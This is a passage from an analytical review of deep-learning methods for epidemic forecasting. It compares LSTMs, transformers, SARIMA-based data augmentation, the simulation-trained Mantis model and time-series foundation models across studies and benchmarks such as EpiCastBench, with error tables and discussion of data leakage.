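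How well a network transfers to a new place also depends on its design. In *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) forecast influenza-like illness, measured as a share of visits to doctors, one to four weeks ahead in ten US regions. When they trained and tested on the same regions, an LSTM that forecast all four weeks at once had a mean squared error of 0.449, and PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short segments, had an error of 0.439. When they tested on regions left out of training, PatchTST's error rose to 0.449 and the LSTM's rose to 0.609.

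The LSTM was thus nearly as good as the transformer in the regions it was trained on, but 36% worse in other regions. Ten regions may be too few for it to learn what they have in common. The test is also easier than forecasting a new epidemic, because influenza arrives in much of the US at about the same time each winter. If the training regions covered the same winters as the test regions, the networks had already trained on the shape of those seasons.

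### Doubling a single series

Another remedy is data augmentation, which creates extra training data from the series itself. Javeri, Toutiaee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Neural Networks for Time-Series Forecasting using Data Augmentation and AutoML*, had 376 days of US deaths, from 26 February 2020 to 7 March 2021. They inserted an artificial value halfway between each pair of days. To get it, they used SARIMA, the version of ARIMA with a repeating cycle, to forecast the next day, and averaged the forecast with the current day's count:

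$$y_{t+1/2} = \frac{y_t + \hat{y}_{t+1}}{2}.$$

If 1,000 people died today and SARIMA forecasts 1,100 deaths for tomorrow, the half-day value is 1,050. Adding these half-day values roughly doubles the length of the series, to 750.

Javeri and colleagues tested three networks with and without the extra values: an ordinary feed-forward network, a network that compressed its input with GRU layers, and a convolutional LSTM. They chose the designs by automated search, in which software tried many networks and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. They trained on the first 60% of the series and tested on the rest. The table gives the symmetric MAPE in percent, which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the outcome.

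| Model | 1 day ahead | 7 days ahead | 14 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 27.8 | 17.4 | 24.1 |
| SARIMA | 15.4 | 19.4 | 25.4 |
| Feed-forward | 15.9 | 22.8 | 26.0 |
| Feed-forward, augmented | 14.4 | 19.4 | 24.3 |
| GRU | 18.9 | 22.2 | 28.7 |
| GRU, augmented | 15.3 | 18.1 | 21.8 |
| Convolutional LSTM | 18.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Convolutional LSTM, augmented | 16.4 | 22.8 | 30.5 |

Augmentation improved all three networks' forecasts at every horizon from 1 to 14 days, by about 10% to 13% on average. With augmentation, the feed-forward and GRU networks usually outperformed SARIMA, but the convolutional LSTM still did worse than SARIMA at 1, 7 and 14 days.

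Persistence beat every network at seven days, because a persistence forecast exactly a week ahead repeats the count from the same weekday. At 14 days, only the augmented GRU beat it. A baseline that always used the count from the same day of the previous week would have been much harder to beat at the other horizons too.

Augmentation probably did not work by making up for a shortage of data. SARIMA calculated the half-day values from the same counts, so they contain no new information about the epidemic. They do give the network SARIMA's forecast. Up to a week ahead, this forecast was better than those of all three networks without augmentation, except at three and four days, when the convolutional LSTM was slightly better. Adding SARIMA's forecast as an ordinary input, without doubling the series, would show whether the number of examples mattered.

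For the first half of the series, the inserted values came from a SARIMA model fitted to all 376 days, so they also leaked some information from the test period. The leak was probably small because SARIMA has only a few coefficients. In other ways the comparison favoured SARIMA. Javeri and colleagues refitted it every five days during the test but trained the networks only once, and for each horizon they reported the version of SARIMA with the lowest error.

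The feed-forward network also shows why networks shouldn't be judged by their size. It had two layers of 1,024 units, or about 1.1 million weights, and roughly 190 overlapping training examples before augmentation, yet its one-day error was within 4% of SARIMA's.

### Training on simulated outbreaks

A simulator can produce as many epidemics as training requires, including kinds that have never happened. Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025), in *Mantis*, trained a network on more than 400 million simulated days and no real data, then used it to forecast real outbreaks without further training.

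Their simulator uses compartmental models. For diseases that spread from person to person, each susceptible person's daily rate of infection is

$$\lambda(t) = \beta(t)\, s(t)\, m(t)\, \frac{I + \alpha A}{N}.$$

Here $I$ and $A$ are the numbers of infectious people with and without symptoms, $\alpha$ is how infectious people without symptoms are relative to those with symptoms, and $N$ is the population. The factor $s$ varies with the season, and $m$ adds occasional superspreading. The transmission rate $\beta$ jumps to a new random value at random times, which produces several waves.

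Suppose $\beta$ is 0.3, $s$ and $m$ are both 1, and 1,000 people in a population of a million are infectious, all with symptoms. The rate is then 0.0003 a day, so if 900,000 people are susceptible, about 270 become infected that day. If $\beta$ drops to 0.15 the next day, perhaps because of a lockdown, new infections roughly halve. A second program then turns the infections into data like a health agency's, with missed cases, delays and noise. Mantis trains on these reports to predict what comes next. Dudley and colleagues also simulated diseases that spread through insects or the environment, and varied the length of illness, immunity and interventions.

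The simulator is now public. *Reservoir* (Dudley, Magdaleno and Eisenberg, 2026) describes a dataset of 500,000 simulated outbreaks covering one billion days, an average of about five and a half years each. According to the paper, Mantis was trained on Reservoir data, although the current release is more than twice as large as the training set in the Mantis paper. Each outbreak includes reported cases, hospital admissions, deaths, wastewater levels and visits to doctors. It also includes the true number of infections and the true reproduction number, which nobody can observe directly in a real epidemic. Researchers could use these to test whether a model can distinguish a fall in infections from a fall in testing.

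Reservoir's simulated governments can close schools or workplaces after infections pass a threshold, so a network can learn that restrictions often follow steep rises. This may help only if real governments react similarly. The default settings discard outbreaks that die out immediately, so a network trained on the remaining outbreaks could overestimate the danger from the first few cases of a new disease.

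### How Mantis did on COVID-19

Dudley and colleagues tested Mantis on weekly COVID-19 deaths in US states. They compared it with forecasts from the US hub and with SARIMA and LSTM models that they retrained at every forecast date. A relative score below 1 means that a model's forecasts beat the persistence forecast.

| Model | Relative MAE | Relative WIS | 95% interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
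| Mantis | 0.65 | 0.63 | 91% |
| Hub ensemble | 0.66 | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.67 | 0.63 | 93% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 0.82 | 0.75 | 84% |
| SARIMA | 1.08 | 1.10 | 81% |
| LSTM | 1.37 | 1.54 | 70% |

Mantis was about as accurate as the hub's ensemble. The LSTM was 37% less accurate than persistence, even though it could learn from all the deaths reported up to each date.

The hub models' scores match those Cramer and colleagues published for April 2020 to October 2021, so they are comparable with Mantis's only if Dudley and colleagues tested Mantis on the same weeks and states. The models predicted deaths, which are easier to forecast than cases. Mantis received hospital data as well as past deaths, and a version without the hospital data was less accurate, especially at longer horizons.

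The training data contained no real counts, so no COVID-19 counts could have leaked into it. But the designers knew how the pandemic had gone, and they chose ranges wide enough to include "COVID-like pandemic dynamics", with repeated waves and immunity that fades. A team building a simulator in January 2020 might have chosen differently. The hub's teams had to submit their forecasts without knowing how the pandemic would go, so the near tie overstates how well Mantis would have done at the time.

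Dudley and colleagues ran two further experiments that bear directly on the shortage of data. In the first, they trained Mantis's network only on real COVID-19 data, retraining it as more arrived, and its error was 262% higher than Mantis's. In the second, they trained a much smaller LSTM on the same 400 million simulated days as Mantis, and its error was 89% higher than Mantis's. The table gives both results as errors relative to persistence, assuming that they come from the same test as the main results.

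| Network | Training data | Relative MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Mantis | Simulated outbreaks | 0.65 |
| Small LSTM | Simulated outbreaks | About 1.23 |
| LSTM retrained at each date | Real data | 1.37 |
| Mantis's network | Real data | About 2.35 |

Lack of data was clearly a serious problem for the large network, since training on simulated outbreaks cut its error by 72%. The gain was this large partly because the network was designed for 400 million days of data, and nobody would normally train such a network on a few months of deaths.

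The LSTM results are harder to explain by a lack of data, because the small LSTM apparently did worse than persistence even with practically unlimited training data. It had about 200 times fewer weights than Mantis, so it may have been too small to learn from such varied outbreaks. An LSTM as large as Mantis would have been a fairer test. The two LSTMs in the table also had different designs, so the drop from 1.37 to 1.23 doesn't measure the value of the simulations.

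Results for other diseases also suggest that a long history is not enough. The LSTM did worse than persistence on dengue, smallpox and two measures of influenza. Its error on smallpox was 31% higher than persistence's, even though the records run from 1888 to 1952. The LSTM had a lower MAE than persistence for scarlet fever and hepatitis B, and the lowest of any model for hepatitis B. However, hepatitis B counts fluctuate around a fairly stable level, with few real outbreaks to predict.

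### Simulations and turning points

In Mantis's training data, the transmission rate changes at random times, so the network can't predict from past counts when the next change will come. It can learn how often such changes happen and how large they tend to be, which should make its prediction intervals more realistic. It can also learn to anticipate declines that follow from immunity or the season, but it can't foresee a new variant.

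Dudley and colleagues don't score turning points separately, but one of their examples shows how difficult they are to forecast. Mantis accurately forecast the height of a 2004 dengue surge in the Brazilian state of Alagoas, but put the surge 18 weeks too early. They attribute the error to missing covariates.

They also report that Mantis's relative error eight weeks ahead was lower than that of any hub model four weeks ahead. This is less impressive than it sounds, because relative error is a model's error divided by that of persistence, which gets worse at longer horizons. If persistence misses by 100 deaths at four weeks and 200 at eight, a model whose error grows from 80 deaths to 150 still lowers its relative error from 0.80 to 0.75. More convincingly, Mantis's error in deaths at eight weeks was below the hub models' median error at four.

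*Deep Learning for Disease Outbreak Prediction* (2025) used simulated epidemics to train a network that combines LSTM and convolutional layers to recognise when an outbreak is about to start. In simple epidemic models, this happens when the reproduction number passes 1. All the deep learning models in the study had near-perfect scores when they were trained and tested on one of the simulated datasets. On real data, the new network did better than the other models for influenza, but the study does not report that it did so for COVID-19. High scores on simulated outbreaks may therefore be a poor guide to performance on real ones.

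In one experiment, researchers trained transformers to forecast weekly COVID-19 cases in US states, using data from past respiratory diseases, simulated outbreaks or both. The simulated outbreaks were more useful than the historical data, and the combination worked best, which supports the idea that simulations can make up for a short history. Forecasting the cases caused by each variant also worked better than forecasting the total, which suggests that total case counts leave out important information about variants.

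### Pretraining on traffic, business data and other diseases

Time-series foundation models go beyond epidemic data and train on huge collections of series from many fields. They then forecast a new series with little or no further training. Researchers hope the models learn general patterns, such as trends and cycles, that also occur in epidemics.

Jafari and colleagues ran the same two transformers with and without pretraining, so theirs is one of the cleaner experiments. The target was again influenza-like illness one to four weeks ahead, with about 20 years of weekly data per region. The pretraining sources were influenza hospital admissions, weekly COVID-19 deaths, hourly traffic on Californian roads, and M4, a collection of about 100,000 series from many fields. The table gives the mean squared error.

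| Pretraining data | PatchTST | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.439 | 0.471 |
| Influenza hospital admissions | 0.412 | 0.422 |
| M4 | 0.415 | 0.443 |
| COVID-19 deaths | 0.419 | 0.490 |
| Road traffic | 0.422 | 0.465 |

Pretraining on COVID-19 deaths helped PatchTST only slightly more than pretraining on road traffic did, and it made iTransformer worse. Data from another epidemic is therefore not automatically better than data from an unrelated field. Influenza admissions helped most, which may be because they were more relevant or because they overlapped with the test period. They cover about the last three influenza seasons, and the test period is also at the end of the data. If the pretraining data continued into the test weeks, the networks trained on data closely related to the values they had to predict. The same concern applies to COVID-19 deaths, which run to early 2025,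 but hardly to road traffic.

The gains were small one week ahead and larger at three and four weeks. The study does not report errors around peaks separately. Influenza peaks almost every winter, so 20 years of data contain many examples, whereas a researcher forecasting COVID-19 in spring 2020 had no such record. The experiment also transfers knowledge from COVID-19 to influenza, the opposite of what that researcher needed.

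Jafari and colleagues also varied the amount of influenza data used to train the Temporal Fusion Transformer, which combines LSTM layers with transformer-style attention. Extending the history from three to 20 years cut the model's average error by 27% in a six-month test, but raised its error one week ahead by 29%, from 0.077 to 0.099. The older seasons apparently helped it forecast the course of a season but not the next week. Adding hospital admissions to the three-year version cut average error by 17%, which made up for much of the missing history.

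Only about three years of data on influenza hospital admissions existed. An LSTM with just a few units had the lowest error of any model that used admissions alone, 20% below a larger LSTM and 27% below PatchTST. A smaller network therefore reduced error on this short series without any borrowed data. Adding influenza-like illness as an input reduced the small LSTM's error by a further 10%.

### Where LSTMs rank on 40 epidemic datasets

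*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on 40 datasets, 21 of them on COVID-19. For daily data, the horizons were 7, 14 and 30 days. Two foundation models, TimesFM and Chronos-2, had the lowest typical errors at every horizon. TimesFM had an average rank of 2.21 out of 15 on the longest forecasts, and Chronos-2 ranked best on the shorter ones. Their differences were not statistically significant.

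The LSTM and DeepAR, which also uses a recurrent network, ranked in the middle, and their errors varied widely between datasets. Random forests and other conventional machine learning methods often beat them. Persistence had the highest typical error, although it performed strongly in the US hub. The difference may be partly because the hub used weekly totals, which have no day-of-week reporting cycle.

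The benchmark probably understates the LSTM's accuracy. Panja and colleagues mostly used default settings and trained each network with a single random seed. For every dataset, they used training windows with 24 past values as input and the next 12 as the target. Spain's COVID-19 series has only 65 days, so holding back 14 for testing leaves just 16 training windows. TimesFM and Chronos-2 had already been through most of their training before the benchmark.

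Pretrained forecasting models such as Chronos-2 may also have had an unfair advantage, as language models can when tested on a past epidemic. Most of the COVID-19 series had been public for years when Chronos-2 came out in 2025, so its training data could have included them or copies of them. Data on web searches and page views from the same months would also reveal the timing of the waves, even if the case counts were left out.

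Other studies found less benefit from general pretraining. Dudley and colleagues tried an earlier version of Chronos but left it out of their comparison because it was not competitive. In the influenza study, the best Chronos model had an error of 0.683, compared with 0.449 for an LSTM trained on the influenza data. The LSTM may have done so much better than in *EpiCastBench* because it had about 20 years of data, which would fit the scarcity explanation. However, the two studies also used different versions of Chronos and different LSTM settings.

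Pretraining may work better when it includes knowledge of how diseases spread. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) describes a model that builds its forecasts from learned compartmental patterns. Even without training on the target series, it had lower errors than general foundation models.

*EpiGuard* (2026), a system that uses a language model to assess evidence about outbreaks, chooses from a pool of forecasting models. On official data from China and the US, no foundation model was consistently best. In a test of early warning, the system used only 12 weeks of counts to forecast the next four.

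The foundation models' lead in *EpiCastBench* was least consistent on short series with many zeros, where conventional methods sometimes beat them, especially at short horizons. Chile's COVID-19 series, for example, covers 97 days, and 71% of its values are zero. Data from the early weeks of a new epidemic often look like this, so pretraining may be least reliable when data are scarcest.
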